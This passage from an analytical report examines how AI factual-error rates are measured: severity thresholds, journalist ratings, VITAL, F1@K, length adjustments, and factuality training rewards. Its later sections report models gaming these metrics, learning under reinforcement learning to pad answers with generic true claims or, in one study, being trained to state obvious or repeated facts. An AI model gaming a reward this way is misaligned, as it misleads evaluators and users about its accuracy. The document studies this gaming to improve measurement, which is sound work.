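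- 22% of false claims are major, and affected responses have 1.1 major errors each. This is the result if errors are independent.
- 50% are major, and affected responses have 2.5 each.
- All are major, and affected responses have 5.1 each.

Because m is at least 1, the equation implies that at least 20% of o3's false claims and at least 14% of gpt-5-thinking's were major. If all of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, its affected responses would average 7.1 false claims each, while its average response has only 7.5 claims in total. Nearly every claim in those responses would have to be false, so severity very likely explains some of the gap for that model.

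The share of responses with any error, major or minor, would largely separate the effect of severity from the effects of clustering and variation in length. If that share were 50% for o3, clustering and variation in length would account for the fall from 70% to 50%, and severity for the fall from 50% to 22%. OpenAI's grader had to find minor errors anyway to produce the claim-level rate.

OpenAI doesn't define "major" errors in its report on GPT-5. The grading instructions it published are for LongFact and FActScore, and under them the grader only marks each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI also compared the grader with people only on whether claims were correct, not on how serious the errors were.

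When most errors are minor, a grader's mistakes about severity could greatly inflate the measured rate of major errors. Suppose a fifth of o3's false claims are major, and the grader wrongly labels a tenth of the minor ones as major. If errors are independent, the share of responses that appear to contain a major error rises from 20% to 27%, even if the grader correctly judges whether each claim is true.

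### Journalists' ratings of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, defines the threshold and reports results above and below it, both of which are missing from OpenAI's chart. In the study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 by asking 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", in 14 languages.

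The journalists rated each answer as a whole. On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that wouldn't materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. The table gives the results for the general accuracy question, calculated from the published counts. A few "don't know" ratings count as no inaccuracy.

| Assistant | Responses | With a significant inaccuracy | With any inaccuracy |
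|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Copilot | 675 | 18.4% | 45.3% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 16.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini | 675 | 13.9% | 50.1% |
| All four | 2,709 | 17.1% | 48.1% |

Counting every inaccuracy, instead of only significant ones, nearly triples the share of responses with an error, from 17% to 48%. Gemini had the smallest share of responses with a significant inaccuracy but the second-largest share with any inaccuracy. Copilot had the second-largest share with a significant inaccuracy and the smallest with any. The two products differ by less than five percentage points on each measure, so chance may have played a part, but the choice of threshold can change which product looks more reliable.

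ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time. Its 19.9% is close to OpenAI's 20.6% for the same model, but this is probably a coincidence because the questions, the graders and perhaps the meaning of "major" were different.

The study's best-known figure, and the first finding in the press release from EBU (2025), is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That figure covers sourcing, missing context, editorializing and opinion presented as fact, as well as accuracy. Sourcing was the largest contributor, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, despite its relatively good result on accuracy. The release's figure for accuracy is 20%, slightly above the 17% in the table because it includes misquotation.

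The 45% figure is the share of responses with a problem serious enough to meet the study's threshold. It isn't a rate of false answers, because an answer can be entirely true and still fail for citing no source. The study doesn't give an error rate per claim because the journalists didn't count claims.

The journalists received written definitions, videos and examples of each rating. Project teams then checked whether the evidence supported each issue rated as significant and whether the classification was right. This would catch minor errors that a journalist had rated too harshly. The study describes no such check for answers rated as having minor issues or none, so serious errors that a journalist missed could have stayed in those groups. It also doesn't report how often two journalists would give the same answer the same rating.

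### A false key claim in a long answer

Rating by hand took hundreds of journalists, so researchers have tried giving the job to a language model. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, developed a set of measures called VITAL, which work on individual claims. (Miriam Wanner also led the 2024 comparison of ways to split biographies.) GPT-4o does each step:

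1. It splits the response into claims, as in FActScore.
2. It ranks the claims by how important they are for answering the user's question, ignoring whether they are true.
3. In the same step, it labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important".
4. It checks the claims against reference documents.

Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the documents support. The response-level version is the share of responses with at least one unsupported vital claim. Neither measure includes errors in claims that aren't vital.

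To test these measures, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of every answer, one with the most important fact falsified and one with it left out. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to, GPT-4o correctly answered the Apache. In the falsified version, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and left the rest the same.

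The questions were either single-answer, asking for one particular fact (like the one about Geronimo), or open-ended, asking for something like a biography.

| Measure | Original | Key fact falsified | Key fact omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single-answer questions* | | | |
| All claims supported (FActScore) | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |
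| *Open-ended questions* | | | |
| All claims supported (FActScore) | 83.6% | 78.8% | 83.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 82.7% | 75.4% | 82.9% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7% | 73.8% | 45.5% |

When the answer to the user's question became false, FActScore, the share of all claims that are supported, fell by only 6 percentage points, while the share of vital claims that are supported fell by 24. One additional false claim would account for most of each fall. Original answers to single-answer questions had 22.4 claims on average, of which 4.3 were vital, so one more false claim lowers the first share by 1/22.4, or 4.5 points, and the second by 1/4.3, or 23 points.

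A key error raises the claim-level error rate less in a longer answer. When Wanner and colleagues scored only the first few claims of the falsified answers, precision was around 60%. It rose as they included later claims, most of which were true background. A model could therefore lower its claim-level error rate by adding correct trivia to a wrong answer.

Omitting the key fact barely changed either precision score, because the remaining claims were as accurate as before. The share of responses with an unsupported vital claim fell slightly, because there were fewer vital claims to get wrong. VITAL has separate measures for omissions, which use a list of facts drawn from the reference documents. The share of single-answer responses missing at least one vital fact on that list rose from 54% to 68%.

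The response-level measure detects falsified key facts best, but it also flags 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of these flags presumably reflect real mistakes by GPT-4o, while others may occur because the documents don't mention a true claim. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence that the answer to the question is wrong.

The measure would be worse at detecting falsified facts if it counted all claims, not only vital ones. If 17.4% of an answer's 22.4 claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 99% of unaltered answers contain at least one unsupported claim. That share would be lower if errors clustered in some answers, but falsifying a fact could still raise it only a little.

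### Who decides what is important

The main objection to measures like VITAL is that importance is a judgement, and GPT-4o made nearly all the judgements in the test. It chose the fact to falsify and later decided which claims were vital. The results show that GPT-4o is fairly consistent with itself about what the key fact is, but they don't show whether users would agree, because the test included no users.

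GPT-4o labelled 19% of claims vital in answers to single-answer questions but 39% in answers to open-ended ones. Wanner and colleagues point out that the facts in a biography have no obvious hierarchy, so it's unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. With more claims labelled vital, the falsified fact was one of about 12, so vital precision fell by only 7 points.

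Weights would avoid a sharp cutoff, but someone has to choose them. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that decline steadily with rank, but left them out of the main measures because using them means treating each claim as strictly more important than the next. Such weights may not change the results much. If 20 claims are weighted from 20 down to 1, the top claim makes up 20/210 of the total, or 9.5%, compared with 5% under equal weights.

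A more serious problem is that a claim can matter little to the question and still do harm if it is wrong. If an answer about what a painkiller treats also gives the maximum dose, a model ranking claims by relevance could reasonably call the dose "less important", even though an error there is the most likely to hurt somebody. VITAL would then ignore an error that a severity measure should catch.

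Severity also depends on the reader. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed a man's conviction, but they had reopened it while his appeal was under way. Many readers would call this a minor error, but a BBC journalist called it "materially inaccurate and materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to lead to a complaint.

In its August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose prompts on which errors are likely to have serious consequences, rather than judging individual errors. One of the three sets consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On this set, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models, cut factual error rates by over 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, about twice the reduction on the other two sets. But both rates count any factual error, so even on this set an error in the year a drug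 was approved counts as much as an error in its dose.

### Repeating an error that a user reported

Users can also identify the errors that matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on user-flagged conversations, like those in the GPT-5.5 comparison. OpenAI measures both the share of responses containing an error and how often the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning.

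Counting repeated errors avoids having to guess whether an error was important, because a person cared enough to report it. The grader looks only for that known mistake instead of checking every claim in the answer, so extra claims don't raise the rate.

Users can only report errors they notice. Someone who asks for a drug dose usually doesn't know the right one, so a plausible but dangerous figure may go unreported, while an obvious mistake about a football result gets reported. Users can also report a true claim as an error, and a model that repeats the claim then appears to repeat an error.

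The measure also does not count new errors. Suppose a model repeats the flagged error in 10 of 100 conversations and makes only other errors in 40 more. Its successor repeats the flagged error in 2 and makes only other errors in 48. Repetition has fallen by 80%, but half the conversations still contain an error. A model can also avoid the flagged error by stating a different wrong date or by leaving the subject out.

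Finally, some improvement would appear even without a better model, because answers vary between attempts and the model that made the original error wouldn't repeat it every time. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol partly corrects for this, because both models answer afresh. But OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its prior models. If some of the flagged answers were GPT-5.6 Sol's, the test selected conversations in which that model had already failed, which favours Astra.

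## Scores that reward completeness or adjust for length

A model can avoid a known mistake by leaving out the subject, and it can lower both error rates in the same way. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per response and 5% of them are false. If errors are independent, 64% of its responses contain an error. If it instead keeps only the three claims it is surest of in each response, and 2% of those are false, 6% of its responses contain an error. Both error rates fall, but each response loses 17 claims, about 16 of them true.

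Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem in FActScore, which leaves out refusals and, as they define it, doesn't penalize a model for stating fewer facts. They recommend reporting the score with the share of prompts the model declined and its average number of claims. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's averaged 46. The average Vicuna biography therefore had about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

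When these figures are published side by side, readers must decide for themselves how long a biography should be and which model is better. Each remedy below produces a single score or ranking that includes a judgement about length.

### A penalty for very short responses

The public FActScore software adds a penalty that isn't in the paper's definition of the score. By default, it multiplies the precision of any response with fewer than ten claims by:

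exp(1 − 10 / n)

where n is the number of claims. A response with five claims, all of them supported, gets exp(−1), or 37%, instead of 100%. A response with 11 claims, of which only five are supported, has no penalty and gets 45%.

The biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators checked had about four claims per sentence, so the threshold is between two and three sentences. The penalty therefore mainly affects models that answer in a line or two. It would affect few responses from the 12 models in Min and colleagues' larger comparison, which all averaged at least 16 claims per biography.

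The penalty lowers the score of a biography with fewer than ten claims but does not reward length beyond that, so a biography with 10 claims and one with 60 get the same score if their precision is the same. The threshold also makes sense only for prompts that call for a long answer. If a user asks where Marie Curie was born, the correct answer has one claim, and the penalty would reduce its score to about 0.01%.

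A penalized score also can't be turned back into an error rate. Subtracting the five-claim response's 37% from 100% would give an error rate of 63%, although none of its claims are false.

### F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, proposed a score that gives credit for length up to a target. They introduced it with their LongFact prompts. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, U the number of unsupported claims, and K the number of supported claims that a complete response should contain. Then:

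- Precision = S / (S + U)
- Recall = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. A response with no supported claims scores zero, so a model can't raise its score by refusing to answer.

With K = 64, the value in LongFact, a response with 19 true claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 19/64, or 0.30, and an F1@K of 0.45. A response with 68 true claims out of 80 has a precision of 0.85, but its recall is 1 because it has more than 64 true claims, and its F1@K is 0.92. The longer response scores about twice as high, although it contains 12 errors and the shorter one contains one.

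This ranking may be right for someone collecting facts to check, since the long response contains 49 more true claims. The short response is probably better for someone who will act on all of it without checking.

F1@K can rise even when most of the added claims are false. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + U + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the short response, that is any claim with a chance above 23%. If the model adds 40 claims to that response and only 10 are true, F1@K rises from 0.45 to 0.47, while the claim-level error rate rises from 5% to 52%.

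Above K, recall can't rise any further, so another claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the response's average claim. Using this score therefore implies a judgement that true claims are valuable enough to excuse many false ones, but only until the response reaches K.

The formula also works properly only if every claim is different. If the short response stated all its claims twice, it would have 38 true claims out of 40, and its F1@K would rise from 0.45 to 0.73 without any new information. An evaluator can prevent this by removing duplicates, but overlapping claims are harder to catch. If an extractor splits one fact into four claims, they count toward K as much as four separate facts would.

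### How the choice of K changes the ranking

LongFact and VeriScore both set K to the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test. VeriScore calculates a separate median for each set of prompts. The table shows how the same two responses score with three of VeriScore's values of K and with LongFact's.

| K | Where the value comes from | 19 true claims of 20 | 68 true claims of 80 |
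|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | VeriScore, conversations that ChatGPT users shared | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 21 | VeriScore, requests for simple explanations | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 32 | VeriScore, LongFact prompts | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 64 | LongFact | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The short response ranks first if K is 21 or less and second if K is 22 or more. Even for LongFact prompts, VeriScore's K is only half the original value. VeriScore extracts fewer claims from the same text than SAFE does, and Song and colleagues also tested different models and limited answer length. F1@K scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable, even on the same prompts.

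A median also depends on which models are compared. If an evaluator adds several wordy models, K rises and every response below the new target loses points, even though the response itself hasn't changed.

Song and colleagues note that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalize a short, direct answer when other models add unrequested background. In their tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0 out of 100. The November version averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5, which they attribute to lower recall.

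A single K also works poorly when prompts need different numbers of facts. On the shared ChatGPT conversations, the small model Mistral 7B scored 54.8 and GPT-4o scored 51.5, although Mistral 7B trailed GPT-4o by 13 to 27 points on the other five sets. One possible reason is that many of these conversations call for few facts or none, so a good answer can contain far fewer than K facts.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) make a more basic objection to K. They argue that models' behaviour can't determine how many facts a good response should contain, because that depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. F1@K also gives the same credit for any true claim, however unimportant.

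### Recall against a list of important facts

Min and colleagues give an example of a response that is accurate but incomplete. A biography of Mary I of England states that she was queen, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but omits how she regained that place and came to the throne. Every claim in the biography can be true, and the omission would not raise either error rate.

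Detecting it requires a list of what the biography should contain. Jafari and colleagues build such a list automatically for each prompt:

1. A program retrieves documents on the subject, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for LongFact prompts.
2. A language model extracts short factual statements from the documents, and the program groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group.
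3. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic.
4. Another prompt asks a language model whether the response states or clearly implies each fact.

Factual recall is the share of the listed facts that the response covers. In the weighted version, each fact counts in proportion to its importance. To calculate importance, Jafari and colleagues convert the fact's two ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and take their weighted sum. The weights are adjustable, and they set them equal in their main version.

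Suppose a list has three facts, with ratings of 5 and 5, 4 and 4, and 2 and 1. Their importance scores are 2, 1.5 and 0.25, which add up to 3.75. A response that covers only the first fact has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 53%. A response that covers only the other two has an unweighted recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 47%, so weighting reverses the ranking of the two responses.

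Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts and 200 prompts from LongForm, a set of instructions that a language model wrote to match existing texts. The table gives the LongFact results with all facts weighted equally. The number of claims is the published ratio of claims to listed facts multiplied by the average number of listed facts per prompt, 7.4.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per response (derived) |
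|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5% | 37.9% | 32.2% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 34.7% | 30.7% | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.4% | 35 |

Gemini had the highest recall and the lowest precision. It made about 21 more claims per response than GPT-4o mini, but only about two more supported claims. These counts are approximate because the published precision is an average over responses. Gemini's recall was only 1.8 percentage points higher, so its longer responses did not bring a proportionate gain in completeness. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-4o mini had the lowest precision on LongFact, but this contradicts the paper's table.

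Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than recall. This holds for all six models on the biographies and the LongForm prompts, where recall never exceeded 11%, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. Jafari and colleagues also varied the length of the list and found that models were fairly good at covering the few most important facts but much less reliable on the full set.

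The absolute figures are a poor measure of how often the models are wrong, because a claim counts as supported only if the retrieved documents support it, and most claims were neither supported nor contradicted. On the biographies, the highest precision was 14%. In 2023, Min and colleagues' annotators had found 58% of ChatGPT's claims about the same 183 people supported. Newer models are unlikely to be so much worse, so the narrower evidence probably explains most of the difference.

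The recall figures also depend on how the list was made. The extraction prompt specifies facts that offer "new insights or something unusual about the topic", and a conventional biography would omit many of these without being bad. The paper describes salience as separate from relevance, but the rating prompt defines salience as importance "for answering the query", so the two ratings may largely measure the same thing.

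With a reference list, the evaluator decides what a response should include instead of how long it should be. A claim that isn't on the list doesn't raise recall, even if it is true and useful. It doesn't lower recall either, so recall alone would favour a model that writes everything it can. Only precision can penalise extra length, and it doesn't penalise detail that is true but irrelevant.

### Rejecting responses that don't answer the question

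An evaluator can also check whether a response is adequate before checking its facts. FACTS Grounding, a test that Jacovi, Wang and colleagues released in 2024 for Google DeepMind, gives a model a long document and a request about it. Language models first judge whether the response addresses the request sufficiently, and disqualify it if it doesn't. The remaining responses succeed only if the language models also judge that the document supports everything in them.

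The second stage is a response-level measure, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail. Without the first stage, a model could score well by writing one safe sentence about each document.

Suppose that of a model's 100 responses, 60 answer the request without errors, 20 answer it with at least one error, and 20 are vague but contain no errors. Without the eligibility test, 80% of the responses pass. With the test, 60% pass, because the vague responses count as failures. If the evaluator removed the vague responses from the calculation, the score would be 60/80, or 75%, and a model could raise it by being vague whenever it was unsure.

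The 40% failure rate combines the 20% of responses that didn't address the request with the 20% that contained an unsupported claim. These problems have different remedies, so the evaluator should publish both rates.

Under this test, a response has to be long enough to do what the user asked, but extra length after that doesn't raise its score. Each further claim is another chance to fail, so the safest response is the shortest one the judges will accept. Their standard for "sufficiently" therefore has much the same role as K. If they are lenient, a bare summary scores the same as a thorough analysis.

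Med Evidence Bench, the test in Zhao, Yang and colleagues' *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), awards points for the items that physicians expect in an answer, then gives zero to any answer with a listed safety-critical error, such as a misused threshold, however complete it is. FACTS Grounding also rejects some responses outright, but for not answering the question, even if they are accurate.

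### Subtracting points for length

The remedies so far mostly keep longer responses from being penalized for their length. Tests that award points for completeness have the opposite problem, because a model can raise its score by writing more.

OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, is one of these. A grader compares each response with criteria that physicians have written and awards points for those it meets. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, and that unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. To estimate how much length raises the score, it ran several of its models at different verbosity settings. It now subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000:

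Adjusted score = unadjusted score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

A response shorter than 2,000 characters gains points at the same rate. GPT-5.1's responses averaged 4,222 characters, 2,222 above the neutral length, so its score of 64.2 falls by 13.3 points.

| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
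| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. Before the adjustment, the five models rank in the same order by score as by answer length.

The adjustment reflects a judgement that the usual gain from writing more shouldn't count. A longer response raises a model's adjusted score only if the extra text earns more than 2.99 points per 500 characters. If the extra text earns points at the same rate as in OpenAI's experiment, the adjustment cancels the gain, even if that text contains advice that a patient needed.

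A straight line also describes the effect of length on these scores only crudely. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents that work together on medical questions, reports scores by length on the version of HealthBench for clinicians. Responses under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The gain was large at first and then small. Some of the difference may arise because shorter and longer responses answered different questions, but a very short medical answer probably leaves out essential points, and the length adjustment would raise its score.

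At the other extreme, the deduction can remove almost the entire score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the medical model that scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset, before the length adjustment and 3.8 after it. OpenAI's rate for that subset is 3.92 points per 500 characters. If Heo and colleagues used the same rate, the average response had about 8,700 characters, over twice the length of GPT-5.1's. A rate estimated on much shorter responses may be far too high at that length, because a response can't keep earning points once it has met most of the criteria.

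OpenAI's rates support this. OpenAI deducts 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. All five models score about 95 on Consensus, which leaves few points for extra length to add.

Med Evidence Bench, whose questions and answers are in Chinese, uses a similar adjustment. Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases. On average, the score rose by 2.9 points for every 500 characters added, almost the same rate as on HealthBench, though a Chinese character usually carries more information than an English letter. On one part of the test, however, one model's score rose nearly twice as fast as the other's (4.0 and 2.1 points).

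Zhao, Yang and colleagues applied the average rate to all ten models they tested. Their neutral length is the median length of the models' responses rather than a fixed 2,000 characters, so, like K, it depends on which models take part. The adjustment didn't change the ranking on cases built from real laboratory reports. On standardized cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second place to below Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. They call the result a sensitivity analysis and warn that it doesn't remove the influence of length, because the rate comes from only two of the ten models.

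### Could a linear adjustment work for error rates?

HealthBench scores aren't error rates, because a response can lose points for leaving something out even if all its claims are true, and it loses points for a false claim only if the claim affects one of the criteria. Med Evidence Bench shows how much an overall score can differ from a measure of error. Its ten models averaged 97.6% on avoiding the listed safety-critical errors but earned only 30% to 56% of the available points overall.

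Length raises a rubric score, so adjusting for it takes points away from long responses. Because length usually raises the response-level error rate too, the equivalent adjustment would instead excuse some of the errors in long responses.

The claim-level error rate already divides by the number of claims, so it needs an adjustment for length only if claims become less reliable as responses get longer. In biographies GPT-4o wrote at set lengths, the rate rose by 2.3 percentage points between 100 and 200 words, but only by about 0.6 points per 100 words after that. For Kimi K3, which could search for information, the share of unconfirmed claims barely changed with length. A linear adjustment might therefore work for one model over a narrow range of lengths, but using the same adjustment for every model would correct some of them for an effect they don't have.

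A linear length adjustment works much worse for the response-level error rate, which can't exceed 100% and so rises more slowly as responses get longer. Suppose a model's claims are independent and 5% of them are false at every length. An evaluator measures the response-level rate at 10 and 30 claims, finds that it rises by an average of 1.92 percentage points per claim, and uses that slope to adjust every response to a neutral length of 20 claims.

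| Claims per response | Actual response-level error rate | Rate after linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| 60 | 95.4% | 18.6% |
| 80 | 98.3% | −16.9% |

A fair adjustment would give 64.2% in every row because the claims are equally accurate. This adjustment makes the model appear much better at 60 claims and gives it a negative error rate at 80.

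A curved adjustment avoids this. If r is the response-level rate at n claims and errors are independent, the rate at a standard length of n₀ claims would be:

1 − (1 − r)^(n₀ / n)

If a model makes 15 claims per response and 45.8% of its responses contain an error, adjusting to 10 claims per response gives 33.5%, which is the correct figure for a claim-level error rate of 4%. But if errors are independent, the adjusted rate depends only on the claim-level rate, so it provides the same information in another form.

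If errors cluster, the formula overcorrects. With the clustering in the earlier example (a correlation of 0.2 and a claim-level rate of 5%), 32% of 20-claim responses contain an error. The formula adjusts this to 17.5% for 10-claim responses, but the true figure is 23.9%.

Comparing the models at the same length would avoid assuming a formula. OpenAI could run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at several verbosity settings, as it does for HealthBench, and compare the share of responses containing an error where both models make the same number of claims. If errors are independent and half of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, GPT-5.5's share would be about 17% lower instead of 3% lower. That figure would better measure how much more accurate the model has become, but the 3% would still describe the answers users receive at the model's usual length.

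## What happens when a model is trained or filtered on one measure

Developers can also use these measures to change a model's answers, either by rewarding high-scoring answers during training or by deleting doubtful claims before the user sees them. In both cases, the easiest way to get a good score depends on the measure.

### One draft under three targets

Suppose a model drafts a biography with ten independent claims. Five have a 99% chance of being true, three have a 90% chance and two have a 60% chance. The table shows how simple edits change the draft's expected results. The last column gives F1@K, which combines precision with progress towards a quota of K true claims. Here K is 20.

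| Version of the answer | Claims | Expected share of true claims | Chance of no false claim | Expected F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 10 | 89% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Draft plus ten obvious truths | 20 | 94% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Draft plus ten guesses, each with a 50% chance | 20 | 69% | 0.02% | 0.69 |
| Five surest claims only | 5 | 99% | 95% | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | Undefined | 100% | 0 |

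Adding ten obvious truths, such as that the subject was a person, raises the share of true claims without correcting any errors. A target based on the share of answers containing an error gives no credit for this padding. It favours shorter answers, and a refusal gets the best possible score. F1@20 rewards the padding most. It also rewards the ten guesses, because the true ones bring the answer closer to 20 true claims.

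Cutting raises the claim-level score too, so training on that score could make answers either shorter or longer.

### Padding with obvious or repeated claims

Padding can make a very weak model look accurate. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write bad biographies. One version of each model learned to state only obvious things about a person, and another learned to repeat easy facts in different words. The table gives the share of claims that FActScore counted as supported, with and without the paper's proposed correction, also called Core.

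| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 percentage points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies when it stated obvious facts. It did worse when it repeated claims, perhaps because repetition helps only if the repeated claim is correct.

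Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

Core works between extraction and checking, and selects which claims the grader will see. It first gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P

P is the estimated probability that the claim is true, given only generic statements such as "the subject is a person" or "the subject is famous". With natural logarithms, a claim with a 90% probability has a weight of 0.1, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of 4.6. Core then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set follows from another. If a biography states that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize and that she won the 1903 physics prize, Core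 can count only one of these claims, and it keeps the second because its weight is higher.

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, since it removes some of their easy true claims. On medical questions checked with SAFE, Mistral's score for ordinary answers fell from 83% to 71%. Scores with and without Core are not comparable. Core also doesn't automatically catch claims that are informative but off topic, though an evaluator can add a relevance check to the weights.

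### Training on claim-level scores

In later experiments, models learned to pad their answers without anyone training them to do so. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then giving many correct facts about immigration law.

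To discourage such answers, they designed a reward with three parts:

Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of claims VeriScore labels as supported, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judging model picks the answer over the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ weighting the last two.

The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

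| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

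The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores and the least useful answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined these answers and found that the model had added general, true statements that had little to do with the question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also report that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. But in the table, the reward for precision alone increased the number of supported claims. The "+ 1" in the reward may partly explain the difference. An answer with one true claim scores 1/2, while an answer with 20 true claims scores 20/21, so very short answers score badly even without a separate reward for detail.

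The weight on detail, λ, also sets how much precision the model can lose in exchange for extra facts without lowering its reward. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of supported claims raises the reward by about 0.69 × λ, the same as a gain in precision of 0.7 percentage points when λ is 0.01 and 7 points when λ is 0.1. With the higher weight, the model made nearly twice as many supported claims as the starting model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers less than half the time.

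Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model without a separate reward for detail (λ = 0). Its claim-level error rate, counting unsupported claims as errors, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. They don't report the response-level rate, but it probably remained high, because the average answer contained nearly 11 unsupported claims. Different implementations of VeriScore supplied the training reward and the final scores, and no people checked the results. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore counts as supported.

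### Training on whole answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a response-level reward. A checking model compares the whole answer with retrieved web passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. An answer with one false claim therefore receives the same reward as an answer with twenty, and "I don't know" receives the full reward.

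They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Across two sets of prompts for long answers, the larger model's error rate per claim fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also used one of these sets, the biography prompts, which allows a rough comparison of the two rewards, though the starting models and graders were different.

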